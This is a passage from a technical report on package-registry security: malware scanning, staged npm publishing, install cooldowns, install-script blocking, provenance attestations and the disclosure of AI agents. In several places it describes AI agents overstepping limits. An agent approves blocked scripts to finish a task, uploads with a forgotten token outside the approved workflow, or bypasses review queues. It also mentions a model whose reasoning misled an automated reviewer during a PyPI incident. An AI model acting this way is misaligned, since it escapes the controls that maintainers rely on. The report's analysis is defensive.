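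False alarms can do damage beyond one publisher. Gooding reports in *OSV Withdraws 157 Malware Reports After Automated False Positives* that the OSV database withdrew 157 false malware reports on May 26, 2026. Amazon Inspector, an automated security service, had wrongly flagged several packages, including FastAPI, a widely used Python framework. Security tools and build systems that relied on the reports could have rejected good software.

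Human review doesn't prevent every false alarm either. In January 2018, npm's staff reviewed an automated warning and wrongly blocked a legitimate publisher's packages. They recognized the error within five minutes, but npm (2018) reported that reversing it took longer because other people, suspecting an attack, had tried to publish their own replacements. A registry that blocks a package therefore needs to reserve the package's name until any appeal is over, in case the block was a mistake.

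### What the scan has missed

OpenSourceMalware predicted that the scan would catch simple malware and exact copies of earlier attacks. It expected the scan to miss packages that start out clean and add malicious code weeks later, and code that runs only at a particular time or in a particular place.

The scan soon missed four new npm packages that contained the same malicious file as the Mini Shai-Hulud attack in May. Eriksen of Aikido found them in September 2026. The file's hash had been public for months, so comparing it with a list of known malware would have been enough to catch them. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* quotes Eriksen calling such a match "a lookup, not a hard problem". npm had not responded to ITPro's questions when the article appeared.

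Nobody outside npm knows how many packages the scan blocked, so the four it missed don't establish a detection rate. Aikido also sells its own malware detection. Still, the miss suggests a failure in how npm applies the scan, which a better detection method would not necessarily fix.

A much larger attack came on August 4, a week after the announcement. Attackers published malicious versions of keyv and other popular packages, and the malware then spread through stolen tokens. Raj (2026), in *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads*, counts 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages. GitHub gave no start date for the scan, so it may not have been fully running by then.

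Some malware campaigns last for years. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. A registry that scans only new uploads would never recheck a package it had cleared, so it also needs to rescan old releases when it learns of new malware.

### Honest mistakes and leaked secrets

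Most agent mistakes don't look like malware. The table gives the likely result for five possible mistakes in tide-tables, assuming the scan looks only for malicious code in the uploaded files.

| Mistake | Likely result of a malware scan | A more suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up code deletes the user's documents | It may raise an alarm, since some malware also deletes files | Run the package in a sandbox |
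| The archive contains an npm token | It passes | Search the archive for secrets |
| The archive lacks the tide data | It passes | Install it in an empty folder and run it |
| High water is 20 minutes late | It passes | Compare the results with published tide tables |
| A dependency is malicious | It may pass, since the malicious code is in another package | Look up all direct and indirect dependencies |

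The registry itself could search every archive for secrets. Many access tokens begin with a fixed series of characters, so a program can find them reliably, but ordinary passwords have no such pattern. GitHub's secret-scanning service already covers public npm packages and notifies the companies that issued any tokens it finds, so they can cancel them. A search before release could instead keep the tokens from becoming public, and it would also catch the Claude Code settings file.

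The other checks in the table require information that a registry doesn't have. For example, npm can't check whether a package gives the right time for high water in a particular harbor. The project's own tests are the best place for that check, provided the agent that wrote the code can't also change the expected answers.

A language model can look for errors that have no fixed pattern, such as a calculation that contradicts the documentation, but its judgment may depend on what else it reads. Anthropic's automated reviewer flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident when it could see the model's reasoning. That reviewer judged actions, not packages, so the result doesn't show how well a model would review a release, but it is a good reason to give an AI reviewer the files and test results without the publishing agent's justification for the release.

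### Approving a staged release

npm made staged publishing generally available in May 2026. npm's *Staged publishing* and its command reference describe the process:

1. A workflow, a person or an agent runs "npm stage publish". npm stores the finished archive in a queue, where the public can't install it. This step never requires a second factor.
2. A maintainer opens the queue on npm's website or lists it from the command line. The website shows the package's name, version, label (such as "latest"), publisher and the archive's hash. The maintainer can also inspect or download the contents.
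3. The maintainer approves or rejects the release and confirms the decision with a second factor. Approval makes the release public.

The short-lived credential from trusted publishing can queue a release but cannot approve it, so an attacker who takes over the release workflow still needs a maintainer's second factor. This protection is lost if an agent can also use the second factor, for example because the secret used to generate the six-digit codes is stored on its machine. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* recommends approving releases from a trusted device.

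If a maintainer rejects a faulty release, users never see it and its version number can be used again, whereas a published number cannot. But rejection also requires the second factor, so an agent that discovers its own mistake cannot remove the release from the queue. It can only stage a corrected version under another number. The maintainer may then find tide-tables 2.4.1 and 2.4.2 both waiting and needs to know which one is wrong.

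The maintainer also needs to check the label, because nobody can change it once a release is in the queue. If an agent stages an experimental version labeled "latest", the maintainer has to reject it and have the agent stage it again.

New packages are a partial exception to the rule that nothing becomes public without approval. Staging originally worked only for existing packages, and npm's command reference still lists that requirement. According to the newer guide, new packages can also be staged, but npm immediately publishes an empty placeholder, version 0.0.0-stage, under the chosen name. The code stays private until it is approved, but an agent that picks the wrong name publicly claims it before anyone approves the release.

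Three attacks in August 2026 show where approval could have helped. In the keyv attack, the first malicious versions came through the project's own trusted publishing workflow. If the maintainers had limited that workflow to staging, the versions would have waited in the queue. A maintainer who checked them would have found a new install script and an unreadable file of about 727 kilobytes.

Later that month, the same limit would have kept the ten malicious versions of the code-generation package openapi-react-query-codegen in the queue. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* explains that any GitHub user could start the project's release workflow by proposing a change and commenting "npm publish".

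The security company Elastic describes a worm that spread only through npm tokens that could publish without a second factor. It could not have spread through a token that can only stage releases.

However, maintainers have to turn this protection on, and a project can still publish some releases directly while others wait for approval. npm warns that the new commands don't make an account more secure by themselves. Maintainers also have to close off other ways to publish, such as tokens that bypass two-factor authentication. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (August 2026) described adoption of staged and trusted publishing as uneven.

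### The Python proposal

PyPI has no such queue, although Python developers have been asking for one since at least 2015. *Upload 2.0 API for Python Package Indexes* (Warsaw, Stufft and Durbin, 2022) proposes a new way to upload releases that would add one. The proposal, PEP 694, is still a draft. Its editors last posted it for discussion on July 29, 2026.

Under the proposal, a publisher opens a session for one version, uploads all of its files and then publishes or discards them together. At present, each file becomes available separately. A user who installs tide-tables during an upload may get the source archive because the ready-built file for their computer hasn't arrived yet.

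The publisher can replace any file in a staged release until it is published. If PyPI supports previews, it also provides a secret link that lets people without upload permission install the staged release. An agent could use this link to test the exact files that users will receive. On PyPI today, the agent has to publish the files first or use TestPyPI.

The proposal doesn't require human approval. Anyone with permission to upload to a project may also publish its staged release, so an agent with an ordinary PyPI token could complete every step alone. PyPI could set a stricter rule. Under the current draft, PyPI would check permissions again at each request, so a maintainer who spots a mistake before the agent publishes could stop it by revoking its access.

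PyPI would reserve a new project's name only while the session lasts and should release it if the publisher cancels. A name badly chosen by an agent would then leave no public placeholder.

### Whether the approver notices a mistake

GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) promised that staged publishing would help teams "catch unintended changes before they reach downstream users". npm's command reference describes it more modestly as "proof-of-presence", meaning that a person took part and authenticated with a second factor. This doesn't prove that the person read the code.

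npm is also making it easier to approve releases in bulk. Maintainers who publish many packages from one repository had complained that approving them individually was impractical. A new feature, which npm is introducing gradually, lets them approve up to 100 package versions with one second-factor check. If careful review takes ten minutes per package, a full batch requires almost 17 hours of reading. Approving it without reading takes a few clicks.

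Mistakes may be too rare to keep an approver alert. Suppose an agent stages 250 releases a year and 2% contain a serious error. Only five releases are bad, so the approver may read carefully for weeks and find nothing. Approving by habit may then seem reasonable, but an approver who does so will let all five errors through.

Earlier cases give indirect evidence about what people overlook. The publishers who leaked Claude Code's settings file could have seen it in a list of the archive's contents. Perhaps many of them never looked, and a queue would at least have given them an occasion to. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the maintainer rejected the malicious contribution after an outsider ran the code and raised the alarm. Reading a plausible change may not be enough to find harmful code that is well hidden.

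An approver has less to review if they look only at what changed. After downloading and unpacking a staged archive, they can run "npm diff" in its folder to compare it with the current release. New install scripts, new dependencies and unexpected files stand out in the comparison. The approver also needs test results from the same archive, because they could easily miss a wrong number in a long table of tide data.

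Human approval works poorly for a large release. If an agent has rewritten 8,000 lines, the approver can confirm that the tests passed but can't realistically check every line. The operator can require the agent to split the work into smaller releases, but that means more approvals, and the approver may start granting them out of habit. If a change can't be reviewed in parts, the approver could publish it first under a test label such as "beta", so that ordinary installations don't include it.

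Operators can also measure how carefully people review releases by occasionally staging one with a known fault, such as a missing data file, and recording whether the approver rejects it. This test should use a private package, because a careless approval on a public one would send the fault to real users.

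## Waiting periods before installation

Human approval protects users only if the publisher has turned it on and the approver notices the mistake. A waiting period gives other people time to find the mistake. Users can set the wait themselves, or the registry can impose it on everyone.

With a cooldown, the installer takes the newest release that has reached a chosen age. If tide-tables 2.4.1 came out this morning, a harbor website with a three-day cooldown gets last month's 2.4.0, and a website without one gets 2.4.1. If the registry held back every new release for a waiting period, neither website would get 2.4.1 until the period ended. Users have to set up a cooldown themselves, but they can skip it when they need a fix. A registry-wide hold also protects people who have never heard of it, but the registry has to decide which fixes may skip it.

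### Current settings

Since July 2026, Dependabot has by default waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing an update, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The wait does not apply to security updates. It delays only Dependabot's own proposals, so a developer who updates a package by hand can still get a release that is ten minutes old.

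pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has refused releases less than 24 hours old since April 2026, according to stephane-robert.info. Most other installers have a cooldown that is off until someone turns it on. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, counts at least 14 names for the setting.

| Tool | Setting | Default | How to get an urgent fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | cooldown | 3 days | Security updates skip the wait |
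| pnpm 11 | minimumReleaseAge | 24 hours | List exempt packages |
| npm 11.10 and later | min-release-age | Off | List exempt packages (from 11.17) |
| pip 26.1 | uploaded-prior-to | Off | Set the wait to zero for one command |
| uv | exclude-newer | Off | Set the wait to zero for one command, or exempt a package |
| Bundler 4.0.13 (Ruby) | cooldown | Off | Add "--cooldown 0" to the command |
| Cargo 1.100 (Rust) | global-min-publish-age | Off | Override the check once; the lockfile records the choice |

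Cargo's setting, the newest in the table, became stable on November 12, according to *Announcing Rust 1.100.0* (Rust Blog, 2026). NuGet added a similar setting, measured in hours, to a test version of .NET 11 in October. *This Week in Package Management* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that it applies when a developer adds or updates a package.

Some tools automatically make exceptions for security fixes. When Dependabot proposes a security update, it also switches off any cooldown in pnpm or Yarn for that update. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the cooldown if the version in use has been retired or has a security advisory. npm only warns that the cooldown is blocking a fix. Most of these exceptions depend on an advisory. If tide-tables 2.4.2 corrects high-water times that were 20 minutes late, probably nobody will file an advisory, and the correction will wait like any other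 release.

### Cooldowns that did not apply

In May 2026, a contributor to the build tool Nx installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old, although the project had set a seven-day cooldown. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that the project used a version of pnpm that was too old to support the setting and ignored it. Credentials stolen in the attack contributed to the malicious release of Nx Console a week later.

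Older versions of Cargo also ignore the setting, but they at least print a warning, according to *Dependency cooldowns in rust* (ekse, 2026). pnpm 12 stops with an error if it finds a setting it doesn't recognize. That will help with future settings, but it won't help with old copies of pnpm still in use.

A misspelled setting can also disable a cooldown. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) describes a repository that had no cooldown because its maintainers had written "default: 4" instead of "default-days: 4". An agent can also miss a cooldown set in a developer's home folder if it starts each task on an empty machine. To test a cooldown, an operator can use the agent's machine to request a version published that day and check that the installer refuses it.

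A company can enforce a waiting period without relying on each machine's settings by putting a proxy between its computers and the registries. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a proxy that holds back npm and PyPI releases for seven days. It blocked 71 downloads in its first 12 days, and all those Jurković checked were normal releases. For Ruby packages, the community server gem.coop offers an address where new releases appear 48 hours late. The delay works with any version of Bundler that uses this address.

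### How long to wait

Attacks on popular packages usually last hours. In September 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other npm packages that together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says npm removed them after about two hours. Malicious versions of LiteLLM and Telnyx were each available for less than four hours. A one-day cooldown would have prevented installation of the malicious versions in all of these cases.

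GitHub bases its three-day default on a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. It concludes that a cooldown could have kept out most of the malicious releases. William Woodruff, an early advocate of cooldowns, examined ten attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week. He estimated that waiting a week or two would reduce exposure by 80 to 90% (Brockmeier, 2026, *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*).

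These reviews probably overstate how well cooldowns work, because attacks become widely reported only after someone finds them. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious Python packages, mentions one that stole cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. No practical wait would have stopped most of its 37,100 downloads. GitHub's examples of short-lived attacks also include the 2023 attack on Ledger Connect Kit, a cryptocurrency library. But applications fetched the newest copy of that library while running, so an installer's cooldown would not have protected them.

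The evidence for choosing seven days over three is weaker. GitHub doesn't say how many of the 21 incidents each waiting period would have stopped. PyPI's response times suggest that three days is often enough once someone has reported a package. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 92% of them within 24 hours. A three-day wait would therefore usually leave about two days for someone to notice the malware and report it.

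Seven days is nevertheless the more popular choice among projects that set their own wait. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135 had turned on its cooldown by the end of April 2026, before it became the default. About 64% of the general delays they set were seven days. Many maintainers added a cooldown after a warning from a security checking tool. One such tool, zizmor, warns about any wait shorter than seven days, so it may have influenced the choice of seven days more than the maintainers' own judgment did.

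### Who finds the bad releases

Paterson argued in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (April 2026) that people who wait to install new releases are using everyone else as unpaid testers. If a release is malicious, the people who install it right away get hacked, somebody notices, and the registry removes it before the others' cooldowns expire. Other critics asked what would happen if everyone waited, since the attack might then go unnoticed until the wait was over.

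Woodruff replied that people who wait are relying on security companies, which make money by finding malware quickly. These companies examine new releases whether or not anyone has installed them. He also expects that some people will always want the newest version.

The two attacks on PyPI packages in March support both sides. A group of trusted reporters flagged the Telnyx malware, and their reports triggered an automatic block. The LiteLLM malware was noticed because it crashed victims' machines. Nobody seems to have counted how many attacks were first detected by victims and how many by scanners.

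Paterson's objection is stronger for honest mistakes. Security companies have no reason to check tide times. If every harbor waits three days to install tide-tables 2.4.1, nobody uses the release in the meantime, so the error goes unnoticed and they all get the wrong times on the third day. The maintainer can prevent this by running each new version at one harbor first and checking the results.

### A queue for every release

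Paterson wants the registry to accept a release at once but wait some days before letting the public install it. During the wait, scanners could examine the release, anyone could read the changes, and volunteers could try it out. The registry would also notify all of the package's maintainers, so someone whose agent had published without permission would have days to stop the release. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better than cooldowns, but thinks it would be hard to take instant publishing away from people who are used to it.

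Debian, a Linux distribution, has worked in a similar way for decades. A new version of a package first goes into a collection called "unstable". It moves to "testing" after 2 to 10 days if it builds and meets requirements on dependencies and serious bugs. The wait depends on the update's urgency and whether the package has automated tests. People who use unstable have chosen to get new software early, which largely answers the free-rider objection.

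Debian is only partly comparable to npm, because Debian's own maintainers prepare its packages, while npm takes uploads from the public. A public registry could copy Debian's delay much more easily than the maintainers' work.

Urgent fixes are the main difficulty. Attackers can find a flaw by reading its security fix, and a commenter on Brockmeier's article pointed out that language models can now quickly turn a fix into an attack. If the queue showed every change publicly, as Paterson suggests, attackers could study a fix for days before users could install it. A registry could let maintainers mark a release as urgent and skip the queue, but a thief with a maintainer's credentials could then do the same, as could an agent trying to finish its task.

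Another reader suggested that only releases with a security advisory should skip the queue, since an advisory draws attention that an attacker might not want. A third replied that anyone can file an advisory. Paterson suggests companies could pay for a faster manual review, and Nesbitt would like a shared, funded service to review urgent fixes. Either would need qualified people available at all hours.

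A hold also slows down developers who maintain several related packages. Suppose a new feature requires changes to four packages, each of which needs the new version of the one before. With a three-day hold, the last one becomes available after 12 days. The registry could avoid this delay by letting people install a queued version if they ask for it by number. The hold would then work much like a cooldown that the registry turned on for everyone, and an agent could get around it by specifying the version number.

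### New files in old releases

An age check can fail if someone can change a release after it is old enough to pass. Before July 2026, when PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, an attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to a three-year-old version of tide-tables. A tool that checked only the version's original release date would have accepted the file.

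The LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks prompted PyPI's developers to block new files on releases more than 14 days old, although PyPI knew of no attack that had added files to an old release, according to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). The main objection was that some projects add files to old releases to support new versions of Python. PyPI checked the 15,000 most popular packages and found that only 56 had added files for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. An agent that tries to add files after the deadline now gets an error and has to publish a new version.

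The rule still lets someone add a file on day 13, when the release is old enough to pass a seven-day check based on its original date. pip and uv should catch that file, since PyPI's index gives an upload time for each file. A shorter limit would prevent more of these late additions but disrupt more projects. In roughly a year, 1,295 projects added files to releases at least 14 days old, and 2,008 added files to releases at least three days old, according to a database query in *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a discussion among Python developers.

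PyPI advises users not to rely on the rule yet, because installers cannot check whether a release is closed to new files. It plans to make this possible once Python's developers agree on the new upload system proposed in PEP 694.

### Waiting and agent mistakes

A waiting period works well when someone notices the mistake before the period ends. Suppose an agent publishes a faulty release, tide-tables 2.4.1, on Friday evening and the maintainer withdraws it on Sunday. A harbor that waits three days before installing new releases never installs it.

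If nobody notices until Wednesday, the cooldown can make things worse. The harbor may have installed 2.4.1 on Monday evening. When the maintainer publishes the corrected 2.4.2 on Wednesday, the harbor's cooldown rejects it until Saturday, and the maintainer can't make the harbor install it sooner. The harbor then has the wrong times for about five days, as long as if it had not waited. Developers of Dart's package manager have discussed skipping any version that was soon followed by a newer one, reasoning that the newer one probably fixed something in it. That rule would not have helped here, because 2.4.2 came too late.

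Some mistakes stay hidden far longer than any reasonable waiting period. Datadog points out that accidentally insecure code passes every waiting period. The npm vulnerabilities that Robinson and colleagues studied took almost five years on average to fix.

A cooldown can't protect a password in a published archive, because anyone can download the archive immediately. A registry-wide queue could, but only if it kept the files private during the wait. Paterson's queue would expose the password immediately because its list of changes is public. For a service where agents share written instructions, Paterson proposes a second review by the agent's owner, who is more likely to recognize a secret that shouldn't be there.

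Neither a cooldown nor a queue would have protected the scanners that installed Mythos 5's package, because they would skip any cooldown and would get the same files from a queue.

### Blocking install scripts

Cooldowns reduce the chance of installing a bad release. Blocking install scripts limits what a bad release can do during installation, even if the release is months old. npm 12 blocks these scripts by default, as pnpm had started doing 18 months earlier.

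The block matters because install scripts run with all the permissions of the person installing the package. In August 2025, an install script in a malicious version of Nx stole developers' credentials and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories. Socket writes that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation.

According to Trent (2026) in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, if a package needs its install script, a developer can approve it with the command "npm approve-scripts", which records the decision in the project's package.json file. Developers should have few scripts to approve. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites an older figure that 2.2% of npm packages have install scripts. At that rate, a project with 500 dependencies would have about 11 packages with install scripts.

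The block doesn't limit a script once someone has approved it. An agent whose build fails because of a blocked script may approve the script just to finish its task. To prevent this, the operator can require a person to review every change to the list of approved scripts. Pip still carries an equivalent risk because it can run a package's build code just to find out what the package depends on.

The table lists a suggested wait for each kind of release. The lengths are judgments based on the cases above, since no study has directly compared different waits.

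| Kind of release | Suggested wait | Other precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Routine update | Three days, or seven if delays cause little trouble | Use a lockfile between updates |
| Fix for a security flaw that attackers are exploiting | None | Request that exact version and keep the cooldown for everything else |
| Correction of an ordinary fault that affects the project | None after a successful test | Override the cooldown for that version only |
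| Package the project has never used | Seven days | Check who publishes it, since an attacker can wait longer |
| Update with a new install script | Same as a routine update | Keep the script blocked until someone has read it |
| Release prepared by the operator's own agent | Until a person approves it | Run it at one site before publishing it |
| Release containing a password or token | Waiting doesn't help | Cancel the password or token immediately |

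## Provenance attestations and what they prove

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where and how a package was built. An installer can use it to immediately compare where a new release came from with where the project's releases normally come from.

### What an attestation contains

If the JavaScript version of tide-tables uses the workflow configuration described earlier, the attestation for version 2.4.1 contains roughly these fields.

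| Field | Value for tide-tables 2.4.1 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact hash | Hash of the published archive | Ties the statement to one exact file |
| Source repository | harbor/tide-tables | Identifies the project |
| Commit | Identifier of one saved state of the code | Lets a reader look up that code |
| Workflow | publish.yaml, run from the tag v2.4.1 | Identifies the automated process |
| Signer | Certificate in the workflow's name | Lets anyone check the signature |

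deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* also lists details of how the build ran and the date on which the attestation entered a public log.

The commit named in an attestation can be slightly earlier than the one the workflow built. Some workflows change the version number, commit the change and publish the new commit. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues found in *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) that the attestation then records the commit that started the workflow.

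### Signing and checking

npm and PyPI both use Sigstore, a public signing service. With older methods such as PGP, a maintainer had to protect a private key for years, and users had to find out which key to trust. With Sigstore, the workflow uses a new key for each signature:

1. The publishing job gets an identity token from GitHub, as it does for trusted publishing.
2. The job creates a pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to the workflow.
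3. The job signs the statement, which includes the archive's hash, and discards the private key.
4. Sigstore enters the signature in Rekor, a public log.
5. The registry stores the attestation with the release.

To verify the release, a program recomputes the archive's hash, checks the signature and the certificate, and uses the log to confirm that the certificate was valid when the release was signed. It must also compare the repository and workflow with the ones it expects. Without that comparison, a stranger could build a fake tide-tables in their own repository and publish it with a valid attestation.

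A comparison of signers across releases shouldn't require an exact match, because the certificate includes the branch or tag, which often changes with every release. Santos-Grueiro found that a rule requiring an identical signer would raise an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced this to 13.9%.

The standards project SLSA defines levels of build security. At Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the provenance. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't influence another or reach the signing credentials. According to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance meets Level 2. Level 2 is enough to expose an impostor who can't run a workflow in the real repository.

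Python's *PEP 740* specifies how publishers upload attestations and installers retrieve them. It leaves open whether PyPI should require attestations and whether pip should check them. Trail of Bits, which helped build the feature, explains in *Attestations* (2024) that most projects already using trusted publishing needed no changes to start producing attestations.

### How many releases have one

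Adoption figures vary widely because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Share with provenance |
|---|---|
| All packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io (Rust) and RubyGems, by latest release, 2026 | 2.0 to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Uploads to PyPI in 2025 | 17% |
| Randomly chosen npm packages that publish regularly, 2026 | 25.9% |
| Popular npm packages that publish regularly, 2026 | 51.4% |

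The first row comes from Solarin and colleagues, the second from PyPI (2025) and the last two from Santos-Grueiro. The first figure is low partly because it includes packages that nobody has updated for years. An installer that required provenance for every package would reject more than nine in ten, but it could reasonably require provenance for projects that always provide it.

No major installer appears to check provenance attestations by default. npm has a separate command, "npm audit signatures", that checks existing attestations. pnpm has an optional rule, "no-downgrade", that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. NuGet's registry can add its own signature to packages, but *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that installation doesn't enforce that signature by default.

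### Mastra: the missing attestations

Mastra is a framework for building AI agents. On June 17, 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of 143 of its npm packages in 84 minutes. SafeDep's *Mastra npm Scope Takeover* traces them to the account of a former contributor, which had been inactive for 16 months but could still publish. The attacker's only change to each package was to add a dependency called easy-day-js. It looked like a popular date library, but its newest version installed a program that targeted cryptocurrency wallets.

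Mastra's own releases, including version 1.42.0 of its core package, came from its build workflow and had attestations. The attacker published version 1.42.1 with a personal token, and neither it nor the other malicious releases had attestations. Mastra had not configured npm to reject token uploads, so npm accepted all the malicious releases.

An installer that required provenance for Mastra's packages would have rejected all of these releases. SafeDep suggests that "npm audit signatures" would have too, but that seems doubtful, because the command normally checks the attestations it finds and doesn't fail when one is missing.

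pnpm's no-downgrade rule makes this comparison automatically, but it also blocks legitimate releases. When Santos-Grueiro tried to install the latest versions of 1,000 popular npm packages with the rule turned on, 16 installations failed. Fourteen of them failed because of semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for users of an older version. Among 997 recently updated packages, 76 failed.

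The rule can catch an attack only if the package already had provenance. Of 1,654 npm packages that attackers compromised since April 2023, 17.5% did. LiteLLM had none before the attack on it, so the rule would not have stopped the malicious versions.

Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. The rule flagged 17 of them, while a strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36. But the rule flagged all five that the cooldown would have let through, so using both would have stopped every release in this small sample. Attackers could adapt, however, because pnpm checks only whether provenance exists. Of the 17 flagged releases, 15 could have passed if the attackers had added provenance, for example by building the package in their own repository.

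Maintainers can avoid false alarms by publishing every release, including urgent fixes, through the same workflow. In April 2026, the uuid project published a security fix for three older versions. pnpm blocked only the one a maintainer had uploaded by hand, and accepted it after the project released it again through its workflow. An agent that switches to a manual upload when the workflow fails would cause the same problem, which is another reason to have it stop at the first error.

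### TanStack: valid attestations on malicious releases

The 84 malicious TanStack releases appeared on May 11, 2026, and covered 42 packages. Tanner Linsley's account for the project, republished in traeai's *Postmortem*, establishes that the releases came from two runs of TanStack's real release workflow and used the project's trusted publishing connection. The account doesn't mention attestations, but SLSA writes that the releases had cryptographically valid ones, with the correct repository, workflow and branch.

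Linsley's timeline shows how the attacker got control of a workflow that nobody had altered:

1. The attacker proposed a code change from a copy of the repository. A workflow for measuring package size ran the proposed code automatically. Its trigger, "pull_request_target", skipped the approval that GitHub can require for first-time contributors.
2. The code put altered files into a cache that the release workflow also used. The attacker then removed the visible changes and closed the proposal, but the altered files stayed in the cache.
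3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. This started the release workflow, which loaded the altered files and ran the malware in them.
4. The malware stole the job's identity token and published directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed.

The attestations were valid because the malware ran inside the approved job. Fulcio and npm could confirm that the token belonged to TanStack's release workflow, but not that the workflow's normal steps had produced the archive. The certificate had to name TanStack's repository, but the attacker could choose which file to sign. Anyone who followed the attestation back to the main branch would have found ordinary code.

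According to the SLSA project, these attestations did not meet Level 3, because the shared cache and the exposed token both broke that level's isolation rules. Several news reports had described them as Level 3. A build service that met those rules would have blocked this attack. On GitHub, a project can work toward Level 3 by using a shared release workflow instead of writing its own, but it then has to trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

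GitHub has since made the first step harder. In June, it changed its standard tool for fetching code to block the most common unsafe use of this trigger (GitHub, 2026). The change doesn't cover workflows that fetch the code with other commands or that start from a comment.

Checking the result of each workflow run would have exposed the malicious releases, but checking for the expected repository and workflow would not have. Both runs failed, and a failed run shouldn't publish anything. SLSA estimates that an alert for releases from failed runs could have detected the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the releases from an outside researcher about half an hour after the first ones appeared. Linsley considers the project lucky that the malware broke the tests, since a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

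Similar cases have followed. Santos-Grueiro counts 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers, most of them presumably TanStack's. The no-downgrade rule flagged none of these versions. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised npm package with valid provenance in September.

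### Rebuilding as a further check

An independent party can test an attestation by rebuilding the package from the recorded commit and comparing the result with the published archive. A clean rebuild of a TanStack package would not have contained the malware.

Harmless packages often fail this test too. Solarin and colleagues tried it on 4,500 npm packages with attestations. They rebuilt 72.4% of them, and 73.2% of those matched the published code, apart from harmless differences such as timestamps, so only about 53% of the packages passed. The most common causes of mismatches were changed versions of build tools, files that the workflow generated, and edits it made to the source code.

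A maintainer can make tide-tables easier to check by pinning its build tools and using only standard build commands in the workflow. A failed match would then be a better sign that something is wrong.

### What an attestation shows about an agent's release

Like the trusted publishing exchange, an attestation identifies only a workflow. It doesn't show who wrote the code, whether a person read it or whether it is correct. If nobody notices an agent's wrong tide calculation, publish.yaml signs the release like any other, and every field in the attestation is accurate. The same happens if the agent adds a malicious dependency, as in the PromptMink case.

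Attestations are more useful for detecting releases that an agent publishes outside the approved workflow. If the agent finds a forgotten token and uploads from its own machine, the release will lack the usual attestation, as Cline 2.3.0 did. If the mistake happens inside the workflow, the maintainer can start looking for the cause at the commit recorded in the attestation.

Requiring attestations might not have stopped Mythos 5's package on PyPI. The package was new, so it had no earlier releases or known repository to compare with. The model could perhaps have created its own repository and workflow, and the attestation would have named them correctly.

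SLSA's Source Track, a separate set of requirements for source code, addresses part of this gap. It covers evidence of how a commit entered the repository, such as whether the project's review rules applied and which accounts took part. With this evidence, an installer could refuse a release whose code had skipped review. But the evidence would show only that an account approved the change. The account's owner may have approved it without reading it, or an agent may have been using the account.

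### Recording that an agent took part

Developers usually record an agent's involvement in a commit trailer, a line at the end of the message that describes a code change. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes agents that add themselves as co-authors or write "Generated by" with their name, but other agents leave no trace.

Some projects also ask for disclosure of AI use. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) cites picoclaw, which requires contributors to state whether a change is fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. Terraform, a tool for managing computing infrastructure, asks agents to identify themselves in the title of a proposed change and offers faster processing in return. That gives honest contributors a reason to disclose, though the study found it unclear how often disclosures appear.

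People can omit a commit trailer that identifies an agent without meaning to hide anything. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which language models wrote all the code for a computer-checked proof. Only 788 of the project's 2,778 commits, or 28%, identified an agent. In the early months, agents ran on developers' computers, and their commits automatically carried the developers' names.

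A course described in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) used a commit trailer that could also read "Agent: none". This separates commits declared to be human work from commits with no declaration. A project could automatically reject the undeclared ones, which would catch forgotten trailers but not false ones.

False trailers are easy to write because Git, the system that stores the commits, accepts any name. The TanStack attacker made the malicious commit under an invented "claude" identity with no connection to Anthropic. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) reports that the malware also added co-author lines to its own commits, apparently to make them look like ordinary teamwork.

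A name can mislead even when no one has faked it. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) searched for signs of coding agents in the fixes linked to published security advisories, and discarded 29 of 498 matches because they came from a person's name rather than an agent's.

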